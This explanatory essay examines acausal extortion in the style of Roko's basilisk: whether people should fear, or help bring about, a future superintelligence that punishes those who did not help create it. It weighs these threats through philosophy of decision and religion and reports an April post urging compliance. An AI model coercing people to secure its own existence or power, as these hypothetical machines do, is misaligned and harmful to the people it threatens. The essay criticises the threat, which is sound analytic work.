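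However, a rival doesn't need the opposite goal. Interstice argued that if only one machine will control the future, helping one makes another less likely to win, and every machine whose chances you reduce has a reason to discourage your help. The user answered that two very similar machines might regard themselves as the same one. Interstice replied that if people could change the result only that slightly, the machine would have no reason to threaten them. The user then suggested that the machine would care about even tiny changes in its chance of controlling a universe. Interstice said that any machine that lost by those changes would care too, and that the discussion was going in circles.

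Interstice's point about symmetry holds whenever a person's help makes one machine more likely to take control at the expense of others, because the others lose whatever probability it gains. But help might instead bring the same machine into existence sooner, which would leave no rival worse off. A person today would have trouble knowing that her help was of this kind.

The user also thought rival machines that don't care about humans might agree to threaten us together despite having very different goals, since each would like to exist in more possible worlds. In the April post, he finds it implausible that machines using timeless decision theory couldn't cooperate, since people developed the theory largely to solve coordination problems. Interstice saw no reason to expect this particular alliance, because machines with inhuman values would probably differ from each other as much as from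 machines that cared about people.

Interstice even guessed that machines with roughly human values might be the largest single group. Developers who partly succeed in giving machines such values would produce similar results, while failures could produce any goal. In an invented example, if 20% of possible machines had roughly human values and the other 80% were divided evenly among 1,000 unrelated goals, each of those goals would belong to only 0.08% of machines. Machines able to cooperate might also agree not to threaten anyone, because carrying out threats wastes resources, so their ability to cooperate doesn't show what they would agree to do.

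Rivals could also act against the threatener instead of its targets. In the April post's example, a machine expects to lose a millionth of the territory it could reach, because a friendlier superintelligence objects to how it treats humans. Punishing people would be worthwhile only if it increased the share of possible worlds containing the machine by at least a millionth. The author thinks an increase that large is very plausible and that a millionth probably overstates the risk, but gives no way to calculate either figure.

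### Paying the first threatener

Interstice also answered that giving in to one threatener encourages more, and compared this to the payments English rulers made to Danish raiders, known as Danegeld. Danegeld became a byword for paying someone to go away and so inviting them back. A person who gives in to the machines most inclined to extortion gives other machines a reason to threaten her too, and to punish her for having given in. Interstice expected the machines inclined to extortion to be a minority, and so thought the safest course was not to act on any particular threat one could imagine.

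In the example, complying is worth 1,000 units because it reduces the chance of punishment by one in a million, from 2 in a million to 1. Suppose that being known to comply attracts new threats, which add 1.5 in a million to that chance. The chance of punishment for complying is then 2.5 in a million, and complying makes her 500 units worse off than refusing. The extra danger could be much smaller, and nobody knows how many machines would threaten her because she is known to comply.

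These counter-threats depend on tracking as much as the original threat does. If tracking is zero, neither machine can influence her by really punishing people, so there is nothing to cancel. The cancellation argument is therefore most useful as a backup for someone who suspects that human tracking isn't quite zero.

### Pascal and the other gods

Philosophers have discussed an argument of the same form for centuries. Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose little if not. By this reasoning, belief has infinite expected value at any nonzero probability that God exists.

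The many-gods objection is that Pascal considered only one god. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. Another god might punish Christians, or reward people who honestly doubted. The best version of the objection uses Pascal's own infinite reward, which is still infinite when multiplied by one in a trillion. Worshipping any god that might exist therefore has infinite expected value, and so does doubting if some god might reward doubters, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one course to another.

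Pascal's defenders can reply that some gods are more probable than others. Millions of people have worshipped certain gods, and can offer testimony and arguments for their existence. A god that a philosopher invents to reward atheists has no comparable support. If several choices might lead to an infinite reward, it seems sensible to make the one most likely to do so, even though the usual calculation gives them all the same infinite expected value.

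This reply works better for acausal threats in one respect. The harm in the example is finite, so the ordinary calculation already favours avoiding the more probable punishment. But there is worse evidence about which punishment is more probable. Believers can cite scriptures that describe what God wants, and we have no such testimony from a future superintelligence. The fame of Roko's post isn't comparable, because the people who repeat its argument don't claim any contact with a superintelligence.

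In the April post, the user argues that the comparison with Pascal ends here, because people might build the threatener on this planet within a few decades, and it would have causal as well as logical connections to its targets. This makes the threatener more credible than an arbitrary god, but it makes machine B more credible too. Evidence that superintelligences are coming doesn't show whether refusing or complying is more dangerous, just as proof that some god exists wouldn't show which god it is.

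*Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that if humans can deal meaningfully with any distant superintelligence, they can probably deal with many. The post compares us to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have their own laws and relationships. A target who imagines only one threatener leaves out the other superintelligences.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

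Both sides have treated "we can't tell" as if its meaning were obvious. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a more careful account in *Cluelessness*, a 2016 paper about how we can choose well when we can't foresee most consequences of our actions.

Her example is someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of their journeys home, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a slight delay will almost certainly change which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the helper's choice. The difference between the two possible children's lives probably matters more than one safe crossing.

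Greaves doesn't think such effects actually cancel out. She compares them to a random walk, in which someone steps forward or backward at random. The steps partly cancel, but the walker's average distance from the start still grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 8 steps after 100 to about 800 after a million. Similarly, the unforeseen results of an action can add up to something very good or very bad.

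Greaves argues that their contributions to expected value do cancel. One of the possible children might start a war, but the helper has no more reason to think that stopping would lead to that child than that walking on would. The helper should therefore give the two possibilities equal probability, so they make no difference to the decision. Greaves calls this relation between possibilities evidential symmetry. The rule that such possibilities should have equal probability is the principle of indifference. By the same rule, someone who knows nothing relevant about a coin should give heads a probability of one half.

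Some acausal threats are probably examples of simple cluelessness, in which we have no more reason to expect one outcome than its opposite. A machine that punishes people for eating porridge seems no more likely than one that punishes them for not eating it, so neither possibility gives anyone a reason to change what they eat.

A well-known difficulty with the principle of indifference is that the probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are divided. Greaves gives the example of someone about to pick a book from a shelf where each cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 1/2. If they are *n* separate colours, it is 1/*n*. One response is to use only natural divisions of the possibilities. Greaves thinks the principle is much less problematic than critics claim.

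Treating possibilities as equally likely can support several answers, depending on how we list them, and it is hard to say which division of possible superintelligences would be natural. One participant in January suggested 10¹⁰⁰ as a modest figure for the possible minds on each side, which leaves any particular threatener with a negligible share of the probability. The user objected that this treated all possible bargains as equally likely. If we instead divide machines into those that punish refusal, those that punish compliance and those that punish nobody, each group gets a third. If we count rivals, machines that regret existing and protectors of humanity as three separate kinds that punish compliance, compliance looks three times as dangerous as refusal.

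Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and we don't know how to weigh them. Suppose a donor pays for a clinic that will save lives. A larger population may speed up economic growth or strain the water supply. The donor has some reason to expect each effect, so the evidence isn't symmetrical the way it was for the two possible children. Greaves holds that nobody should use the principle of indifference here. She thinks the problem is pressing for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

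The dispute between machines A and B looks more like the clinic example than the porridge example. A's threat is well known and easy to describe, and a machine with an open-ended goal might prefer to have existed sooner, which makes the threat more likely. But any rival that A displaced would have a reason to oppose people who helped A, and yielding may attract more threats. These considerations are weak, but they bear on which threat is more likely, so the evidence for the two isn't symmetrical. The user was therefore right that ignorance doesn't make the probabilities equal.

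Another sign is how little a small piece of evidence would help. If two threats were exactly equally likely, the slightest evidence for one would settle which to fear more. Suppose a target learns that ten more people have read Roko's post. This is at most a tiny reason to think the familiar threat more likely, and it would be strange if that settled the matter, because she still doesn't know how to weigh the threat's fame against the reactions of rival machines.

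The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. If so, dismissing even the porridge case may need a different justification. That wouldn't restore the cancellation argument, which depends on treating A and B as equally likely.

### A range of probabilities

If a target has reasons she can't weigh, she may have no honest way to choose a single probability. Some philosophers recommend imprecise credence, a belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of one number. She might put the chance that machine A is the greater danger between 40% and 60%, and have no reason to choose any particular figure in that range.

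In the earlier example, complying was worth 1,000 units if A was the greater danger and −1,000 if B was. If the probability that A is the greater danger is *p*, complying is worth (2*p* − 1) × 1,000 units on average, minus what is given up to comply, which is assumed to be 10 units in the table.

| Probability that A is the greater danger | Average value of complying | Which choice is better |
|---|---|---|
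| 40% | −210 | Refusing |
| 50% | −10 | Refusing |
| 60% | +190 | Complying |
| Anywhere from 40% to 60% | Between −210 and +190 | Neither is better throughout the range |

At exactly 50%, the threats cancel and she should keep her 10 units. But at 51%, complying has an expected net gain of 10 units. If she insisted on a single best guess, a tiny change in that guess would reverse her decision.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes a demanding rule for such cases. One strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability distribution the person considers reasonable. If each strategy is better under some of the distributions, the two are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. DiGiovanni also rejects averaging the distributions, because that would bring back the arbitrary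 precision that using a range of them was meant to avoid.

By this rule, the threat gives the target no good reason to comply, since complying isn't better throughout the range. But the rule doesn't require her to refuse either, because refusing isn't better throughout the range even after counting the 10 units she would lose by complying. This result is weaker than the cancellation argument's conclusion.

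DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to do the most good impartially should suspend judgment only as far as that aim is concerned. They could still decide what to do for other reasons. A target might similarly decide on ordinary grounds, such as what she can afford or whether it is right to help build a dangerous machine, but she has to set the threat aside as a consideration she can't weigh. If she keeps adding it to the total, it overwhelms everything else and the two choices remain incomparable. The mathematics of imprecise credence doesn't determine whether a rational person may set it aside.

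A more cautious rule is to consider a range of values for *p* and choose the option whose worst average result is least bad. If *p* ranges from 40% to 60%, the worst averages are 1,600 units of harm for refusing and 1,610 for complying, including its cost of 10, so she should refuse. If the range is 45% to 65%, they are 1,650 for refusing and 1,560 for complying, so she should comply. She no longer has to choose a single value of *p*, but the answer still depends on the range she chooses.

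Some philosophers think ranges like these are often too wide. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable set of beliefs would include a probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. They think our ignorance has limits, so we may still be able to make some comparisons. A target might likewise be able to rule out extreme probabilities. But to decide between A and B, she would have to rule out every figure on one side of about 50%, and the considerations in the January exchange don't justify that.

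### Threats that nobody has thought of

The lists of machines and of reasons for fearing them contain only what people have thought of so far. DiGiovanni calls our inability to conceive of many relevant possibilities "unawareness". He groups the possibilities we have missed under a catch-all hypothesis and argues that we know very little about how it would affect a decision.

DiGiovanni argues that even though we can't say which way the missing possibilities point, we can't assume they cancel out, because the possibilities we notice aren't a fair sample. We tend to think of those that interest us or come up in conversation, and a community can keep repeating the ideas its early members happened to have. Fear may make dangers more noticeable, while a bias towards action may make interventions look better. We don't know which way these biases point overall.

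The January discussion seems to be a good example. Roko's post started with the machine that punishes refusal, and most of the others were proposed in response. That machine's prominence is therefore largely a result of the forum's history and is very little evidence about superintelligences. Someone who grew up with stories about machines that punished their makers might find B the obvious threat and have to be told about A.

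Continuing with invented numbers, suppose the threats a target knows about make refusing more dangerous than complying by 1 in a million. Unknown threats might shift this by up to 5 in a million in either direction. The true difference could be anywhere from 4 in a million against complying to 6 in a million in favour of it, so complying could be worth from −4,000 to +6,000 units. Thinking harder about the known threats would leave most of this range in place.

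Thinking of another threat might not narrow it either. DiGiovanni considers a supporter of AI welfare who realises that the campaign could help hostile AI systems gain human sympathy. This counts against the campaign, but it might also suggest that there are other such problems, and it is unclear how many. Similarly, a target who thinks of machine B for the first time learns of one danger in complying, but she also learns that her earlier list of threats was incomplete.

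Even someone certain that A was the greater danger would have to know which actions would help to create it. DiGiovanni calls an intervention's reliability in producing its intended effect "implementation robustness". For example, he estimates how research on controlling AI systems would change the chance that AI systems which disempower humans will determine the future. His estimate ranges from a reduction of 2 percentage points, because the research might prevent a disaster, to an increase of 1, because it might make AI companies complacent. He stresses that these figures are guesses. A frightened target is unlikely to estimate the effects of her own efforts any better.

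DiGiovanni's argument remains controversial, especially the inference that we shouldn't act on a best guess because we can't give precise expected values. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that people can still make decisions when their aims don't fully determine the answer, and defends a "simplicity heuristic" for dealing with unawareness. In *Cluelessness* (2026), a later summary of the argument, DiGiovanni asks for direct criticism of it.

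The user thought machine A, which makes the familiar threat, was simpler than machine B, a rival that punishes people for obeying A. But a machine that punishes nobody is simpler than either, so anyone who prefers A to B for its simplicity would have to explain why they don't also prefer that machine to A.

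## Does the same ignorance undermine confidence that the threat is empty?

A person who can't model a superintelligence can't be sure that it would leave her alone. To rule out punishment, she would have to know what it wants, what options it has and how it chooses, and the usual reassurance is that no human can know these things. When she says it would have no reason to punish anyone, she may mean only that she can't think of one. A mind with concepts she lacks could have reasons she can't imagine. So she has to give punishment some probability, and if the harm is large enough, even a small probability seems to outweigh anything she would give up by complying.

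The April 2026 post uses this to recommend complying with the threat. Its author thinks he has so much more to lose than to gain that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says the threat is empty, and he finds that nobody has met it. He asks readers to imagine that they gave the threatener a probability of 0.1%, behaved as though it didn't exist, and were wrong. He thinks they would probably decide they hadn't fully understood the risk. He concludes that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the threat would comply by speeding up AI progress, although he admits this would be bad too.

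### The danger of complying

A 0.1% chance of a terrible disease is a reason to take a particular pill only if the pill makes the disease less likely or less harmful without causing something equally bad. Likewise, a 0.1% danger from refusing isn't enough to justify the post's recommendation to comply. The post also needs a figure for the danger of complying, and it doesn't give one. Complying would halve the risk if that danger were 0.05% but double it if it were 0.2%, and someone who really can't model a superintelligence can't say which is closer to the truth.

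Complying could increase the danger because it means helping the threatener come into existence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threatener has a 0.2% chance of existing if people refuse and a 0.3% chance if they comply. Suppose also that it would punish 50% of people who refuse and 40% of people who comply, perhaps because they helped too little or helped a rival by mistake. The overall risk of punishment is then 0.1% for those who refuse and 0.12% for those who comply.

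One person's help would barely change the machine's chance of existing. But the argument for complying relies on logical decision theory, under which she should choose as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons as she does. She then has to count the combined effect of all of them speeding up AI progress.

One participant in the January exchange thought the popular version of the worry was somewhat silly for a related reason. The participant argued that people have reason to fear not helping only if others will build a machine that punishes them for it, so builders would first have to coordinate on making this kind of machine instead of any other. The user who had asked the question replied that he didn't expect anyone to choose such a machine deliberately, but that a superintelligence would predictably want to make its own existence as likely as possible. The participant answered that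 wanting this doesn't imply extortion.

The April post's imagined regret doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only the case where refusing turns out worst. Someone who complied and then met a machine that punished helpers would also wish she had taken the danger more seriously. Someone who spent years hastening a technology that harmed other people might wish the same if she learned that no machine had ever cared what she did. People who don't buy a lottery ticket can imagine regretting it if their usual number won, but that doesn't make the ticket a good purchase.

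### What each reason assumes about the machine

The appeal to ignorance is more effective against people who say they are certain the threat is empty. Their three main reasons all assume something about superintelligences.

| Reason for ignoring the threat | What has to be true of the target | What it assumes about a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tracking | Her choice doesn't depend on whether the machine really means to punish her | It knows this, and doesn't waste resources on a punishment that can't influence anyone |
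| Cancellation | She has no grounds for fearing one threat more than its opposite | Machines that punish refusal are exactly as likely as machines that punish compliance |
| A refusal policy | She would refuse any threat | It considers her policy before deciding whether to threaten her |

The argument from poor tracking rests mostly on facts about people. A person hasn't carried out the machine's reasoning, and would have the same thoughts whether it was serious or bluffing. She can consider whether this is true of her without knowing anything about superintelligences. The less she understands about the machine, the more likely it is, so her ignorance supports the argument. But when punishment takes few resources, the argument works only if her tracking is almost exactly zero.

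The argument still assumes that the machine won't waste resources, which a critic can fairly call a prediction about an unknown mind, but it is a modest prediction. A threat is a means of changing what someone does, so an agent that chooses its means has a reason to drop one that can't work. The April post suggests that the machine could save resources by punishing people only in a few randomly chosen worlds. That would help if the threat worked, but if nobody's choice depends on whether the punishments are real, even rare ones gain the machine nothing.

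A machine might also punish people by mistake, or for some purpose other than influencing them, and the argument from poor tracking doesn't rule this out. But a target who knows nothing about that purpose can't tell what conduct would protect her, or whether any would.

Opposite threats cancel out only if they are equally likely. Total ignorance might justify assuming that they are, but people know enough about superintelligences to undermine that assumption, though not enough to tell which threat is more likely.

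A refusal policy depends on the most specific assumption about the machine, that it responds to what people choose. One respondent in January said there was no objective answer to whether acausal extortion works, because people create the incentive for it by choosing to act on such thoughts. This is true only if the threatener responds that way, and a person who can't model superintelligences can't estimate how many would. A firm policy of refusal still helps her, because it also stops her actions from tracking what the machine would do.

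Deep ignorance therefore weakens the argument from poor tracking less than it weakens the other reasons for thinking the threat is empty. Poor tracking removes the reason for complying that the threat was meant to provide, though it doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would be harmless. Even if she stops assuming that the machine avoids waste, she still has no reason to comply, since a machine that punishes people to no purpose might also punish those who comply.

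### Pascal's mugging

A critic can reply that "no good reason to comply" is too weak when the stakes are enormous, because even a tiny chance that complying helps might be worth a great deal. Philosophers discuss this reasoning through a puzzle that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents it as a conversation between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun.

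The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with ten times that amount. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount. Pascal doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. He points out that the mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise, and refuses.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day of life, and puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. Every number in the calculation is finite, so the result doesn't come from the paradoxes of infinity that affect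 Pascal's wager.

Pascal arguably goes wrong by settling on one probability for every promise before he hears how large it is, though he had been more careful about the 20,000 livres. If he gave a promise of *N* days a probability below 1/*N*, no offer would be worth more than his wallet. But it isn't obvious that a promise of twice as many days must always be less than half as credible.

Interstice told the user in January that his own brain was in effect mugging him in this way. The comparison is apt in one respect, because a person who imagines an acausal threat makes up everything the mugger says. She decides how bad the punishment is, and can make it worse without learning anything about the world. The user replied, as he did about Pascal's wager, that people really do expect to build a superintelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who puts the probability of the threat at 1 in 10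 quadrillion, but it doesn't show that complying would help, because the user, unlike Pascal, doesn't know what his mugger wants.

On LessWrong, the mugger usually makes a threat instead of a promise. The post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a person can deal with the threat by committing to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. This policy doesn't help Bostrom's Pascal, because his mugger is offering a trade. It also wouldn't help a frightened target who imagined a machine that rewarded its helpers. The argument from poor tracking still applies to rewards, because paying them uses resources too, so a machine would rather have people believe in a reward than pay it.

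### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected utility theory, which Gallow's imaginary Sia follows, is the prevailing account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to it. Both problems arise for someone thinking about acausal threats, because she can imagine harm of any size and can't assign it a precise probability.

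One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), drawing on Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg game. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. A half chance of $2 is worth $1, as is a quarter chance of $4, and so on without end, so the expected prize is infinite. Someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, although half of all games pay only $2. Monton argues that people who choose this way will very probably end up poor for no good reason.

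Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) takes the opposite side. He defines fanaticism as the claim that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is always better than a modest benefit for certain. In his example, a donor can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research, however small the chance.

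One of Wilkinson's arguments proceeds by small steps:

1. Saving one life for certain seems worse than saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999.
2. That seems worse in turn than saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999 × 0.999999.
3. Each further step lowers the probability by one part in a million and increases the number of lives enormously, so each seems to be an improvement.
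4. After about 14 million steps, the probability of saving anyone is below one in a million. But if each option is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

Wilkinson accepts that one could stop this argument by denying that every step is an improvement, and that some people will consider this a minor drawback. He holds that rejecting fanaticism has worse results, such as making our choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, also find troubling consequences on both sides. They describe "negative" versions of the problem, in which a reckless person would accept a substantial loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous harm.

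The April post's 0.1% isn't especially small, so treating small probabilities as zero wouldn't dismiss it. People do sometimes ignore larger risks, though. In one study Wilkinson cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Someone who accepts the 0.1% could still discount the chance that her complying would make the difference between being punished and being left alone. That chance could be far smaller, but she would need some estimate of it before calling it negligible.

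Wilkinson's defence concerns moral choices, so it supports the frightened target less than it may appear to. Monton also argues that we live only once and have too little time for rare gains to make up for frequent losses. Wilkinson finds this fairly persuasive when people choose for their own benefit, but weaker in morality, because many people's gambles can average out. A target who complies to protect herself is choosing for her own benefit, which is where Wilkinson concedes most to Monton. If she reasons morally instead, she also has to count the harm a hostile superintelligence might do to everyone else if she helped to bring it about, and that harm could be far greater than any harm to her.

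Even someone who is thoroughly fanatical about tiny probabilities of enormous harm needs to know which choice lowers the risk. If refusing were safer by one in a trillion and the stakes were high enough, fanaticism would require her to refuse, almost regardless of what she had to sacrifice.

### Sceptical theism and divine promises

Philosophers of religion have long debated how much people can say about a far greater mind if they claim not to understand its reasons. The modern debate began in 1979, when William Rowe argued that if we can't find a reason that would justify some instance of suffering, there probably isn't one. He concluded that God probably doesn't exist, because a perfectly good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering.

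Sceptical theists reject the step from "we can't see a reason" to "there probably isn't one". The philosopher Stephen Wykstra called this a "noseeum" inference. If you look into a garage and don't see an elephant, there probably isn't one, but not seeing bacteria is no evidence that there are none. Sceptical theists think God's reasons may be more like bacteria, because we don't know how much of what is good or bad we're missing. On their view, we can't assign a probability to some suffering being pointless. *Erik Wielenberg’s argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (2014) describes that probability as "neither high, nor low, nor middling".

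Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, argues that if we can't judge whether God has a good reason to allow suffering, we can't judge whether God has a good reason to lie to us either. People sometimes have good reasons to lie, as a parent might to calm a frightened child. If he is right, believers can't know that something is true solely because God said it, unless they give up this defence against the argument from suffering.

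According to *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013), the sceptical theists McBrayer and Swenson reply that God might lie but, other things being equal, would tell the truth. They say that sceptical theism forbids only judgements about what God would do all things considered. Segal argues in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* that Wielenberg's reasoning is less plausible than the sceptical theists' own, so they can reject it without giving up their own. *Sceptical theism and a lying God*, the published version of the defence from 2014, examines both replies and develops two further arguments for Wielenberg's conclusion.

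An acausal threat includes a promise, because there is no point in complying unless the threatener spares people who comply. If the machine's reasons are beyond us, we can't rule out that it has a reason to punish people who refuse, but we also can't rule out that it has one to punish people who comply. It might find their help inadequate, use them in an experiment, or have a purpose that nobody can imagine. In the notation used for Alice, *r* and *s* are both unknown, and she can't say which is larger. Her position is worse than the believer's in one way, because the machine hasn't promised her anything and she has had to imagine both the promise and the threat.

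The defender could borrow McBrayer and Swenson's reply and say that, other things being equal, a threatener would spare people who had complied. This is reasonable, since punishing them would waste resources. But the argument from poor tracking makes the same assumption about people who refuse. If nobody can tell a real threat from a bluff, punishing refusal also wastes resources. A defender who trusts the machine to avoid waste with people who complied can't then call its attitude to waste unknowable when a critic brings up those who refused. The two sides can still dispute whether a person can track the machine's intentions, and most of the evidence about that concerns people.

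Critics of the threat also make a noseeum inference if they argue, "I can't see what it would gain by punishing me, so it would gain nothing." The argument from poor tracking avoids this inference only for gains from influencing the target's choice, because those depend on what the target can tell. The machine may gain in other ways that she can't see. But if it wanted to harm people for a different reason, she would have no particular grounds for thinking that helping it would keep her safe.

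### Arguments that nobody can check

Interstice also gave the user advice that didn't depend on predicting superintelligences. It can be rational to fall back on common sense when an abstract argument seems strangely compelling and is hard to evaluate precisely. Emotions such as anxiety can make a conclusion feel plausible, and the person feeling them can't easily correct for this. Common sense is the default that has proved relatively sane across the rest of humanity.

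The user objected that this treated an intuition as more likely to be right because more people share it. He pointed out that popular intuitions are often wrong, especially about things humans didn't evolve to deal with, such as a superintelligence. The studies Wilkinson cites support the user's point to some extent, because they show people handling small probabilities badly in much more familiar situations, but nobody has tested common sense on acausal threats.

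Common sense has never been tested on superintelligences, but neither has the argument for complying with their threats. People do have a great deal of experience with similar arguments, in which they are told to make a sacrifice to avoid something terrible and have no way to check the claim. Fraudsters and prophets of doom have used many such arguments, and most people who acted on them regretted it. Common sense summarizes that experience. Even if it is no guide to superintelligences, it is relevant to the case for complying, because that case is a human argument.

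This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't justify dismissing strange dangers in general. An asteroid impact is also unlikely and outside almost everyone's experience, but astronomers can track asteroids and work out whether a proposed deflection would make a collision less likely. Someone deciding whether to comply with an acausal threat can't check whether the danger is real or whether complying would reduce it.

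*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) gives a more formal reason to distrust such calculations. It continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he may be mistaken about his own expected utilities. The two then discuss how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings.

Suppose a person starts out thinking that complying is worth about −10 units, with a standard deviation of 100, so she would be surprised if the true value were more than a few hundred units away. She then calculates a value of +1,000,000 units, but she knows that such calculations have errors with a standard deviation of 100 million. If both distributions are normal, the calculation should raise her estimate by only about a millionth of a unit, so she should still refuse.

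This protection depends on the probabilities she starts with. The normal distribution makes enormous values extremely improbable. If she already thought they were fairly likely, the calculation would change her view much more, and the disagreement would shift to whether her starting point was reasonable. We could answer that with common sense, but the user was asking why he should trust common sense.

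### When more study makes the worry worse

In the January exchange, the user responded to each answer by raising a possibility it hadn't ruled out, and three months later he published the April post. Raemon, who wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* in 2023, had already noticed a similar pattern. About once a month, LessWrong's moderators heard from a new user worried about such threats. People explained why the threats don't work, and the user asked about a special case the explanation hadn't covered. In Raemon's experience, "no amount of explanation is really satisfying", because a person can always wonder whether they misunderstood it.

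To Raemon, many of these people seem caught in a loop, in which worrying about the question strengthens the anxiety that made them ask it. He suggests they consider why they are thinking about the subject. They might be responding proportionately to something important, or they might just be curious. But the fear may also have lost its connection with the original question, or they may be anxious for an unrelated reason and have attached that anxiety to this question. He thinks the last two explanations are more likely for someone who is distressed, but admits that it is hard for that person to tell.

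These are a moderator's observations, not the results of a study. People who found an explanation convincing had less reason to keep writing, so the moderators would have heard more from those who didn't. A belief can also cause anxiety and still be true. Raemon's practical point is that nobody can currently settle the open questions about superintelligences, so a person who has decided to keep studying until she feels certain may never be able to stop.

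He recommends finding something else interesting to think about, and looking after sleep, exercise and time with friends. If someone's friends have been dismissive, he suggests asking one of them to take the question seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person, to understand it well enough to move on. He also recommends talking to a therapist, and seeing a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. He guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention is relevant in more than 30% of cases where the worry has lasted over a month.

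Raemon says he doesn't know what relieves the worry and hasn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. He does know roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion. Some work on AI safety, and others have ordinary jobs, go hiking and make music.
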